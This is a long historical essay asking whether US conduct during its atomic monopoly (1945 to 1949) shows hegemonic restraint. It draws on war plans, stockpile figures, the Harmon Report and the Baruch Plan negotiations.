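# US conduct during its nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949, as a test of hegemonic restraint

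## The four years when only the United States had the bomb

From August 1945 until 29 August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a period historians call the nuclear monopoly. The Cold War began during these years, when the Soviet Union could not answer an atomic attack in kind. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or issue an open atomic ultimatum, and in 1946 it proposed to place the dangerous parts of the technology under an international body. Scholars still disagree about why, and some writers on artificial intelligence now treat the episode as a precedent for a state with a decisive technical lead.

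### From Hiroshima to the Soviet test

Harry Truman had been president for less than four months when American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. General Leslie Groves did much of the planning. He ran the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bombs. American officials in the 1940s estimated that the two bombs killed about 110,000 people. Japanese and other scientists in the 1970s estimated about 210,000, and *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Wellerstein, 2020) argues that there is no defensible reason to average the two estimates. The day after the Nagasaki attack, Truman halted the atomic bombing and ruled that only he could order more.

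In a radio address on 9 August, Truman said that the United States and Britain would keep the secret of the bomb until the world had a way to control it. Few of the scientists involved thought the secret would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin already had a bomb programme by early 1943, according to *80 Years with the Bomb* (Preble 2025). Preble also names Henry Stimson, Truman's first Secretary of War, as a leading advocate of international control, under which an international body, rather than national governments, would run dangerous atomic activities.

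Negotiations on that idea took up most of 1946. In Moscow in December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes had won Soviet consent to negotiate in a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the one Soviet condition was that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, then led work on an American plan. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented a revised version to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards. Neither government changed its position. The Soviet delegation abstained when the commission voted at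 the end of December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Meanwhile, a crisis had broken out over Iran. A treaty of January 1942 obliged Soviet troops to leave the country after the war, but they stayed past the deadline of 2 March 1946. Iran appealed to the new United Nations. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 4 April 1946* (1946) noted a Soviet assurance that the troops would be gone in five or six weeks, and on 8 May the Council gave Iran more time to confirm that they had left. *Cascon Case SOI* (Bloomfield and Moulton, 1999), a short chronology of the dispute, lists American pressure on Moscow "including an implied ultimatum" but does not describe what the ultimatum contained.

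At home, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency separate from the UNAEC. The AEC, chaired by Lilienthal, took over the Army's atomic plants at the start of 1947. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, stresses that the Act dealt with physical custody of the weapons, not the authority to order their use. Under Truman the AEC kept nearly all the bombs, although James Forrestal, who became the first Secretary of Defense in 1947, wanted the armed forces to have them.

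The sharpest confrontation began on 24 June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their occupation zones of Germany. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and waterways into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The United States and Britain flew in more than 2.3 million tons of food, fuel and other goods (Department of War, *The Berlin Airlift*, 2018). The US Air Force also sent bombers to England. They were B-29s, the type of aircraft that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 (Origins, *The Berlin Airlift*).

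The monopoly ended with a Soviet test on 29 August 1949. On 9 September, the director of central intelligence told Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and offered an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr, 2019). Truman informed the public on 23 September, recalling that the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared in November 1945 that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons (Truman Library, 1949).

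### What "restraint" means

A hegemon is a state so much more powerful than others that it can largely set the terms for them. The United States only partly fit that definition in 1945. It alone had the bomb, but Soviet armies occupied eastern Europe, and the US Army shrank from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to the reference work American Foreign Relations.

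Restraint means not using an available advantage to attack, coerce or permanently subordinate others. Much of the argument about these years is over whether the United States had an advantage it could use, since a government's decision to stay out of a war is not evidence of its character if it lacked the means to win.

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop another state from acting. A warning that the United States would bomb Soviet cities if the Red Army marched on Paris would have been deterrence. Compellence is a threat meant to make another state do something or undo what it has done, for example, to make the Soviet Union withdraw its troops from Iran. Most accounts treat deterring an invasion as compatible with restraint, but compellence is coercion by definition. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The United States may have sent B-29s to England to deter Stalin from shooting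 down transport planes or to compel him to reopen the roads.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later, whereas it starts a pre-emptive war because it believes its rival is about to attack. An American atomic attack on the Soviet Union in 1947, for example, would have been preventive, because it would have aimed to stop the Soviets from building a bomb. In *Nuclear monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester sets out the case for such an attack, which is that a war with a few crude atomic bombs might have spared the world a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. He questions the common assumption that the United States "of course" would never have considered it.

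People who credit the United States with restraint can mean that it did not attack, that it did not coerce, or that it accepted limits on its own power. A state can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might extract concessions by hinting at an attack it never carries out, or avoid threats but keep the technology to itself for as long as possible.

Accepting limits is the most demanding of the three because a state must give something up, not merely refrain. In *After victory*, a study of settlements after major wars, John Ikenberry treats it as the central problem for any state that has just won such a war. The winner can dominate, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. He argues that the kind of order that results depends on the winner's ability to make commitments and restrain its power. That ability depends on credible commitment, meaning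 that other states must believe the winner will keep its promises when doing so becomes burdensome.

### Four readings of the same conduct

Suppose that the United States passed all three tests, at least on the surface. Its leaders may have been unwilling to use their advantage, or unable to. They may have had no need to. Or they may have used it after all, in ways that are easy to miss. Applied to each test, these readings give twelve possible explanations:

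| Test | Would not | Could not | Did not need to | Did so in ways that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attacking | Truman regarded the bomb as a means of killing civilians | Too few bombs, bombers and bases to win a war | No Soviet attack seemed near, and the lead seemed safe for years | The bombing of Japan was partly a blow at Moscow |
| Not coercing | Leaders thought atomic threats wrong or reckless | Soviet leaders refused to be frightened | Disputes ended tolerably without threats | Officials dropped hints and moved bombers |
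| Accepting limits | Officials preferred shared control to an arms race | The monopoly could not last, so offering it up cost little | A friendly majority at the United Nations made the limits cheap | The American plan left the bomb in American hands until its late stages |

Several of these reasons can be true at once. Truman may have hated the bomb and also had too few bombs. If so, the useful question is which reason would have been enough by itself.

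The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman used the bomb on Japan largely to impress the Soviet Union, a practice he called atomic diplomacy. American Foreign Relations calls this thesis overstated and reports that historians now agree that ending the war dominated Truman's thinking, but it grants that impressing the Soviet Union was one real motive. Preble accepts a narrower version from the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in which Hiroshima was the last act of the Second World War and Nagasaki the first act of the Cold War. But Wellerstein finds that Truman had no forewarning of the Nagasaki attack, so he could hardly have meant it as a signal, though his subordinates might have.

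### What evidence would tell them apart

It is harder to explain why a third world war did not happen than to explain the First World War, and historians struggle to agree even on the causes of that. Francis Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) sorts the history of American nuclear policy into four strands: what strategists wrote, what officials said in public, what the armed forces built and planned, and what presidents privately thought. These often conflict. David Alan Rosenberg, a historian Gavin quotes, holds that nuclear strategy consists of concrete decisions about war plans, budgets, forces and deployments. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, told Rosenberg that only the president's intentions counted, whatever the plans and forces looked like. For the 1940s, this means that neither a plan for atomic war with the Soviet Union nor a peaceful speech proves whether anyone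 meant to start one.

To establish the "would not" reading, a historian needs private documents in which leaders believed that using the bomb would work and still refused. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) makes the strongest recent case, presenting Truman as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. Its best evidence is a secret meeting in July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, when the military was pressing for access to the bombs. Truman refused, saying that "this isn't a military weapon" but a means of wiping out women, children and unarmed people. In a review of the book, *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder values its reliance on notes made at the time over memoirs, which tend to simplify events in hindsight. Truman's words also accompanied a decision, which makes them stronger evidence than a sentiment in a diary. But he was arguing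 over custody of the bombs, and a president who wants to keep a weapon from his generals has reason to describe it in the worst possible terms. In a second review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross finds that the book treats 1945 to 1950, the years that matter here, more briskly than Hiroshima and Korea.

The "could not" reading depends on military records of how many bombs existed, which aircraft could carry them, and what planners thought an attack would achieve. The relevant records on coercion are diplomatic. The historian Gregg Herken's *The winning weapon* (1988) uses official documents to explain why American diplomats failed to turn the monopoly into Soviet concessions. If he is right that they tried, the attempt counts against any claim that they held back on principle.

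The "did not need to" explanation depends heavily on how long American leaders thought the monopoly would last, since a government that expects twenty safe years has little reason to hurry into a war. Accounts differ widely. Burr, who directs the nuclear documentation project at the National Security Archive, writes that the Soviet bomb came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected. American Foreign Relations says fifteen years, and the publisher's description of Herken's book says that Truman's advisers thought the Soviet bomb was a generation away. These accounts differ partly because officials' forecasts did, but Burr's figure is the safer one for the intelligence analysts. Truman's own announcement of the Soviet bomb is little help, because he assured the public that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account but did not say when it had expected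 one.

An implicit nuclear threat is a signal that lets a rival infer possible atomic use without anyone stating it. Such threats are the hardest uses of the bomb to test for, because a determined reader can find one in any bomber flight. To count one, a historian should want evidence that an American official intended the signal and that someone in Moscow noticed it. Pressure on allies left clearer evidence. According to *American Foreign Relations*, American nuclear diplomacy from early 1947 to mid-1948 involved Britain more directly than the Soviet Union. A search confined to dealings with Stalin would miss it.

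The last difficulty, which better documents would not remove, is that the monopoly happened only once. There was no Soviet or German monopoly to compare it with, and no American one under a different president. The United States was demobilising rapidly and had a small arsenal, a public tired of war, an elected government and a president who disliked the weapon, all at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

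The closest comparison is the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, when Truman had nearly 300 atomic warheads and again did not use them. This seems to support "would not" only weakly, because more had changed than the size of the arsenal. The Soviet Union now had its own bombs, and American Foreign Relations lists among Truman's reasons fear of atomic retaliation against South Korean cities, British disapproval, and a belief that the real attack would come in Europe.

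If the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union with a good prospect of success and chose not to, that disproves the claim that every state with such a lead will use it. One case cannot show how often such states hold back. Whether it disproves even the universal claim depends on what the American arsenal of the late 1940s could do.

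## What the arsenal could have done

### Bombs, aircraft and assembly teams

The United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. These official totals are not dated by month. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts barely fifty bombs in June 1948, while Wellerstein writes on his blog Nuclear Secrecy that the stockpile passed 100 during that year. Both can be right if the official count was taken in midsummer. In that case, the United States had about twice as many bombs at the end of 1948 as it had when the Berlin blockade began.

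A bomb in the official count was not necessarily ready to drop. The early weapons were stored as parts, and a trained team had to assemble each one before a mission. When the AEC reported to Truman on 3 April 1947 on its first three months in charge, it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness's recollection in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

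The shortage began in the factories. In 1946 the Army had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that make a bomb explode, and technical trouble threatened to shut part of the plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the cores and the polonium for the initiators, the small devices that start the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in under five months, so the existing bombs would become unusable unless the plant kept producing it.

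Aircraft were scarce too. An early bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and in 1947 only 22 B-29s could carry one. They belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the long-range bomber force the Army Air Forces had set up in March 1946. According to Battle, SAC had half its full number of men. Curtis LeMay took over SAC in October 1948 and dismissed its senior officers. By January 1949 it had more than 120 aircraft able to carry the bomb and six bomb assembly teams, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

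Even with enough aircraft, crews would have struggled to reach and recognise their targets. A B-29 could strike about 2,000 miles from its base, so it needed airfields in Europe, the Middle East or Asia. The Air Force's target folders held old and often inaccurate information, much of it from interviews with former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union. The United States had no agents there before 1949.

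### What the planners wanted

In September 1945 Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces sent Groves a study of how many bombs the United States would need to cripple the Soviet Union at the start of a war. The study put the minimum at 123 and the ideal number at 466, when the United States had material for one or two. It is in the National Archives' *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (1980), a microfilmed file from the Manhattan Project.

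Norstad's staff picked 15 Soviet cities as first priorities and allotted them 39 bombs, three each for most. They added ten bombs for enemy bases within range of the United States and ten for choke points such as the Suez Canal, for a total of 59. They assumed that 35 per cent of the bombers would not get through and that about a quarter of the remaining bombs would land too far from the target, so only 48 per cent of the bombs would be effective. By this reckoning, they would need 123 bombs (59 divided by 0.48). The same calculation for all 66 cities on their list gives 466.

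Groves replied that the number was excessive. He did not object to the targets, but he thought the staff had underrated the bomb, since an attacker did not have to destroy all of a city to put it out of action. Wellerstein recalculated the totals on Nuclear Secrecy with one successful bomb per city and got about 73 and 179 bombs. The American stockpile did not reach even the lower figure until the second half of 1948.

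In the joint war plans that followed, the United States would bomb the Soviet Union in response to a Soviet attack on American allies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the first plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 cities. The planners did not know that the stockpile held only nine, because the figure was secret. In the next plan, Pincher, 17 Western divisions faced 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from satellite states. The planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of the continent while American bombers attacked the industry that supported it. The air planners chose oil as the weak point because 17 cities accounted for two thirds of Soviet production. But General Frank Everest of the Air Force conceded that there would not be enough planes to use all the bases in the plan.

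Broiler, drawn up in 1947, was the first plan to call explicitly for atomic bombs on cities and to list how many. It assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, and Air Force leaders privately accepted that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions. Halfmoon followed in 1948 and became the first postwar plan approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. It called for Western troops in Germany to fall back to the Rhine and then leave through French and Italian ports. The atomic counterattack would begin about 15 days after the invasion. In early 1949 the planners expanded Halfmoon into Trojan, which included a detailed list of targets.

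| Plan or study | Bombs | Cities | Official stockpile that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Air Forces study, 1945 | 123 to 466 | 15 to 66 | 2 |
| First joint plan, 1946 | 196 | 20 | 9 |
| Broiler, 1947 | 34 in the first attack | 24 | 13 |
| Trojan, 1949 | 133 | 70 | 170 |

The war plan Offtackle, drafted by October 1949, came too late for the monopoly but shows the direction planning had been taking. In *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, the Joint Chiefs' official history, Condit (1996) describes it as a plan reduced to fit the available forces. Strategic Air Command would attack while the Army and Navy secured bases and supply lines. He writes that the strategy of these years conceded the initial loss of both Western Europe and eastern Asia.

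The stockpile fell short of almost every plan, but the plans are a poor measure of need. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris 2013) calls the force levels that American officials declared essential during the Cold War arbitrary, and the early figures support this. Within four years, planners facing the same enemy variously asked for 466, 196, 34 and 133 bombs. The damage a given number of bombs would have done is a more useful measure, and one group of officers tried to estimate it.

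### The Harmon Report

Defense Secretary Forrestal did not believe air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets, and what the attack would do to the Soviet war effort if they did. The Joint Chiefs gave the first question to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, and the second to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon.

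*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 12 May 1949) examined the opening offensive of Trojan, which SAC hoped to complete in about 30 days. Its bombers would attack 30 cities and photograph 40 more in the first two weeks, then bomb those 40 by the thirtieth day. The offensive would use up most of the stockpile.

The committee estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 target areas and injure another 4 million. The attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though repairs could restore some of that. The committee gave a 70 per cent chance of severe damage to three quarters of oil refining, all production of high-octane aviation fuel and nearly half of steelmaking. But electric power would lose only about 1 per cent of its generating capacity, and unskilled labour could quickly repair most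 of the railway lines.

The committee admitted that its percentages were more precise than the evidence allowed. It had meant to compare the damage to each important factory with Soviet needs and reserves, but American intelligence did not know enough about the factories. For industry as a whole, the committee relied instead on the share of Soviet urban land that the bombs would wreck.

They concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or weaken the leadership's control of the population. Most Soviet citizens would take it as proof that their government's propaganda had been right, and would fight harder. The offensive also would not seriously impair the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would eventually slow the army, but when depended on Soviet stocks, about which the Americans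 knew little. An American president who ordered this attack could therefore expect to lose most of Western Europe, at least for a time.

The committee still called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending", because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly, and it urged preparations to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the findings, but thought the committee had been too cautious in estimating the damage to industry, because they expected the speed of the destruction to delay recovery. They treated the predictions about Soviet morale as informed opinion.

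The officers had too little confirmed knowledge of the Soviet atomic programme to assign any bombs to it, and they had no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy much of it by accident. As late as May 1949, then, the United States could not target the programme that a preventive attack would have had to destroy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than four months later.

The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because its instructions excluded the chances of delivery. Vandenberg had assured the other chiefs in December 1948 that the offensive would work as planned. He argued that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, that Soviet fighters could barely operate at night or in bad weather, and that Soviet radar gave too little warning. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, answered that the known facts did not support these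 assumptions. Denfeld had an interest in saying so, since the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money and for a part in atomic warfare. But in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee largely took his side. It found that Vandenberg's staff had oversimplified the intelligence, and that so little was known about Soviet defences that they might be stronger than anyone thought.

The Joint Chiefs then ordered a new intelligence estimate for a technical group to use in making a fresh judgement. According to Condit, the estimate arrived on 25 August 1949. The Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test four days later, before the technical group had finished. Throughout its monopoly, the United States had no agreed view of how many of its bombers would get through.

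### A rough estimate for late 1948

The Harmon figures allow a rough guess at the deaths a smaller attack would have caused. Trojan's 133 bombs and 2.7 million deaths work out at about 20,000 deaths per bomb. The estimate below applies that rate to 50 bombs, the official total for 1948, and to 100, in case the stockpile had doubled by December. It uses delivery rates of 25, 48 and 100 per cent. The lowest is the worst case that Harmon and colleagues tabulated, the middle one comes from the Army Air Forces study of 1945, and the highest is the committee's assumption of perfect delivery.

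| Share of bombs delivered | Deaths from 50 bombs | Deaths from 100 bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 48 per cent | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 100 per cent | 1 million | 2 million |

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people between June 1941 and May 1945, by the usual estimate, or nearly 600,000 a month. On the middle assumption, 50 bombs would have killed about as many people as an average month of the war against Germany. A government that had survived nearly four years of such losses was unlikely to surrender after one more month of them. The comparison is imperfect because the bombing deaths would have been concentrated in the largest industrial cities and within a few weeks, and the committee thought that the engineers and plant managers killed would be very hard to replace.

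Scaling the figures linearly is crude, and most of the errors make the estimate too low. With only 50 bombs, SAC would have skipped the less important targets and kept the biggest cities, where each bomb would kill more people. Trojan assigned eight bombs to Moscow and seven to Leningrad, and when bombs fall close together, each extra one kills fewer people. A surprise attack might also have got more bombers through, since SAC's planners expected the untested Soviet defences to be weakest against the first raids.

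The Harmon committee's figure may well be too low. On the estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, each bomb killed an average of 55,000 to 105,000 people, roughly three to five times the Harmon rate. At the Japanese rate, an attack with 50 bombs, of which between 48 and 100 per cent were delivered, would have killed from 1.3 million to more than 5 million people. The upper end is probably too high for the Soviet Union, because the bombs dropped on Japan hit cities with little warning and almost no defence.

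Estimates of industrial damage are even harder to scale down to a smaller attack. Harmon and colleagues warned against reducing their percentages of industrial damage in proportion to the number of bombs, because a few refineries or engine plants mattered far more than the rest. They also assumed that errors would cancel out over many bombs. With two dozen, the result would have depended heavily on which crews got through. An attack in late 1948 could have left Soviet aviation without fuel, or missed the refineries and achieved very little.

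In late 1948, on any of these figures, the United States could have carried out one of the worst massacres in history, but it could not have counted on winning the war that followed. In 1947, with 13 bombs and 22 aircraft, it could have done much less damage. The decision not to attack is therefore weak evidence of restraint for the first three years of the monopoly and somewhat better evidence for the last year.

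### Was the weakness a choice?

American military weakness in these years may itself have been a form of restraint. The United States came out of the war with its economy intact and its main rivals in ruins. It lacked bombs, bombers and divisions because its leaders had sent the army home and cut the budget, and a government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have done neither.

The budget records give this some support. In July 1948, with Berlin already under blockade, the armed services asked for $29 billion for fiscal year 1950, and later calculated that they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain what they had. Truman had set a ceiling of $15 billion, and in January 1949 he asked Congress for $14.24 billion. According to Battle, he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. Congress gave the Air Force a little more than he had requested, raising it from 48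 combat groups to 58. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the country showed how much it could build when it wanted to, increasing the stockpile from 299 bombs that year to 841 in 1952 and 1,169 in 1953.

Tight budgets do not explain the low production of 1946 and 1947, however. According to the Department of Energy, the United States built 4 bombs in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949, a thirtyfold rise while Truman was holding down military spending. The trouble at Hanford and the break-up of the wartime organisation more likely held production back earlier, though more money might have prevented some of this. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, dates the decision to create a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947. He argues that the organisation, resources and technical knowledge for it had not existed before, and that tight budgets then slowed the work. Moody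 and Condit both wrote official military histories, which tend to be sympathetic to officers who wanted more money, so Moody's admission that money was not the only obstacle deserves some weight.

Mobilising earlier would not have solved the main military problem either. Even if a crash programme had produced the 1949 arsenal two years sooner, the Harmon committee's judgement of Trojan would still have applied. The attack would have caused great destruction without forcing the Soviet Union to capitulate, and the Red Army could still have marched west. Battle counts some 250 divisions for the Soviet Union and its allies by 1948, against fewer than 20 for the West. To win, the United States would have had to rebuild a large army in Europe as well as a bomber force. The Soviet Union would have seen this happening, and American voters had only just got their soldiers back.

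It also matters what the leaders thought they were choosing. Most of the decisions that kept the United States militarily weak were about taxes, inflation and bringing men home. A government that disarms to save money may never have considered using its lead, so disarming for that reason does not show restraint. Truman's fear of provoking Moscow comes closer to deliberate restraint, but he feared starting a war, and a leader with no scruples could have feared that too.

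The shortage of bombs is a much better explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union than for why it issued no ultimatum. Broiler set aside seven bombs for Moscow, and the official stockpile that year was 13. That was far too few to defeat the Soviet Union but enough to threaten its capital, and Soviet leaders had no official figure showing how few bombs there were.

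## The Baruch Plan and the offer of international control

### Stimson's proposal

The United States could use the bomb to bargain as well as to threaten. In July 1945 Stimson had advised Truman to be slow to tell the Soviet Union anything until it became freer, and to look for ways to use the American head start to push it in that direction. He had given up on this by September, when Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, argued that Soviet leaders would resent a demand for internal reform so much that a settlement would become less likely. He thought it more dangerous to keep negotiating with Moscow "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would deepen Soviet suspicion and drive both countries into a secret arms race.

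Stimson proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one in war without the consent of the other two. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson wanted the United States to make the offer directly to the Soviet Union, after talking to the British, because he thought Soviet leaders would not take a conference of small nations seriously. He admitted that he was gambling on their good faith and that they might get the bomb a little sooner as a result. He cared less about whether they got it in four years or twenty than about whether they would be willing partners by then.

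These terms would have given Stalin a veto over any American use of the bomb, and they did not mention inspection. Acheson supported the same direct approach but also wanted inspection, according to the summary of his memorandum in NonPro Archive's *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). He also warned that Soviet leaders would resent being left out if the United States developed atomic energy with Britain and Canada.

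When the cabinet met on 21 September, six people agreed with Stimson outright and three wanted up to six more months, according to the Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He recalled that the country had once scrapped its navy and then slept until the Japanese attacked. The Attorney General wanted to keep carrying "a big stick", and the Secretary of Agriculture was inclined to agree.

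Truman told the meeting that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not of industrial methods, and the notes contain no discussion of halting production or impounding bombs. Stimson's majority had therefore backed sharing knowledge that, as he said, would soon become known anyway. Even this limited proposal caused trouble when it leaked. According to N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC BOMB SECRET*, within a day the *New York Times* was describing a proposal by Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, endorsed Stimson's whole proposal, including the halt in production, but took care to add that it did not involve telling anyone how to build the weapon.

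Byrnes opposed early talks. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he told the Secretaries of War and the Navy on 10 October that he had begged Stimson not to recommend such talks, and that the allies should first see whether they could make a decent peace. At the same meeting Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". By December Byrnes had changed his mind. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests he did so because the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

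By then Truman had committed himself publicly, in a joint declaration on 15 November with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but said they would hold back practical industrial knowledge until the world had "effective enforceable safeguards" against its military use. A United Nations commission would design the safeguards. They also suggested that the commission work in stages, starting with exchanges of scientists and moving on to a survey of raw materials (Truman Library, 1945). The commitment to control was real, but Stimson had advised against this procedure. He had favored a private American offer to Moscow, which instead received a public statement from the three countries that had worked on the bomb together, and later an invitation to join the commission.

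### An authority to own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 Byrnes asked Acheson to turn the declaration into a policy. Acheson's committee included Groves, Bush and Conant, and took technical advice from a board of consultants under Lilienthal. The board's leading scientist was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The State Department released their work at the end of March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

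The consultants started from the fact that making electricity from uranium requires most of the same mines, plants and materials as making a bomb. If every nation ran its own plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended, and the consultants did not believe that inspection alone could do this.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed transferring dangerous atomic work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and the plants that produced material for bombs. Nations could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would not have to determine why a country was operating a plutonium plant, because no country would be allowed to have one.

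The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff would understand any method a cheat might try. It would spread its plants among countries in what the consultants called a strategic balance. If the arrangement broke down and every government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would be far ahead of the others.

One part of the scheme was technically weak. The Authority was to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is impossible, although people believed in it then. Some doubts surfaced within weeks. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that in April Groves convened Manhattan Project scientists to reconsider how much safety denaturing offered. In June Baruch said that the public had overestimated it.

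The report set no timetable. Oppenheimer and the other consultants accepted that the United States would have to supply information whenever the Authority needed it for its work, but not all at the start. In the meantime, the American plants would keep running.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch to present the plan largely because Congress trusted him. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House of Representatives, says the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. Baruch, who was 75, did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He chose his delegates mainly from banking. The members of the Acheson and Lilienthal groups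 declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise.

In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UNAEC on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and its control over the production of bomb material. He reduced its control over mining, which Zaidi and Dafoe say he wanted to leave largely to private companies. His main addition was punishment for offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work, and he wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties for them in advance. The United Nations Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto punishment, but Baruch insisted that none should be able to do so for these offences.

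Baruch thought there would be no time for long debates in the Security Council. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the veto was probably worthless strategically. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by going to war or threatening to, and they could do that whatever the Security Council decided. Giving up the veto would still have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. It could rely on only one other vote, Poland's, in the twelve-member commission. Without the veto, a majority friendly to Washington could find the Soviet Union guilty of a violation and give a war against it the authority of the United Nations.

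### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Five days later Gromyko proposed the reverse order. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported his speech in a cable home that evening. Gromyko read out a draft treaty that would commit all signatories not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and to destroy their stocks within three months. One committee would consider how to share scientific and industrial knowledge, and another would consider policing and sanctions. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in support of the American approach, but the Canadian delegate suggested leaving the veto aside for the moment and working on matters the members had to settle first.

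In July Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". His draft left each state to punish violators under its own laws, which critics took to mean that nobody would punish a guilty government. He replied that the Security Council could impose sanctions, though the Soviet Union would have a veto there. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

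The commission's scientists made more progress than its diplomats. In October their committee reported that it knew of no scientific reason why effective control would be technologically unfeasible. The committee did not consider politics. The Soviet member called the conclusion hypothetical, because it rested on limited information, most of which the United States had supplied.

Soviet policy then shifted a little. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, complained to Moscow that its "passive defense" made the Soviet Union look opposed to any verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The cables, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, are only weak evidence that Stalin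 would have let inspectors in, because Molotov's stated reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not addressing control.

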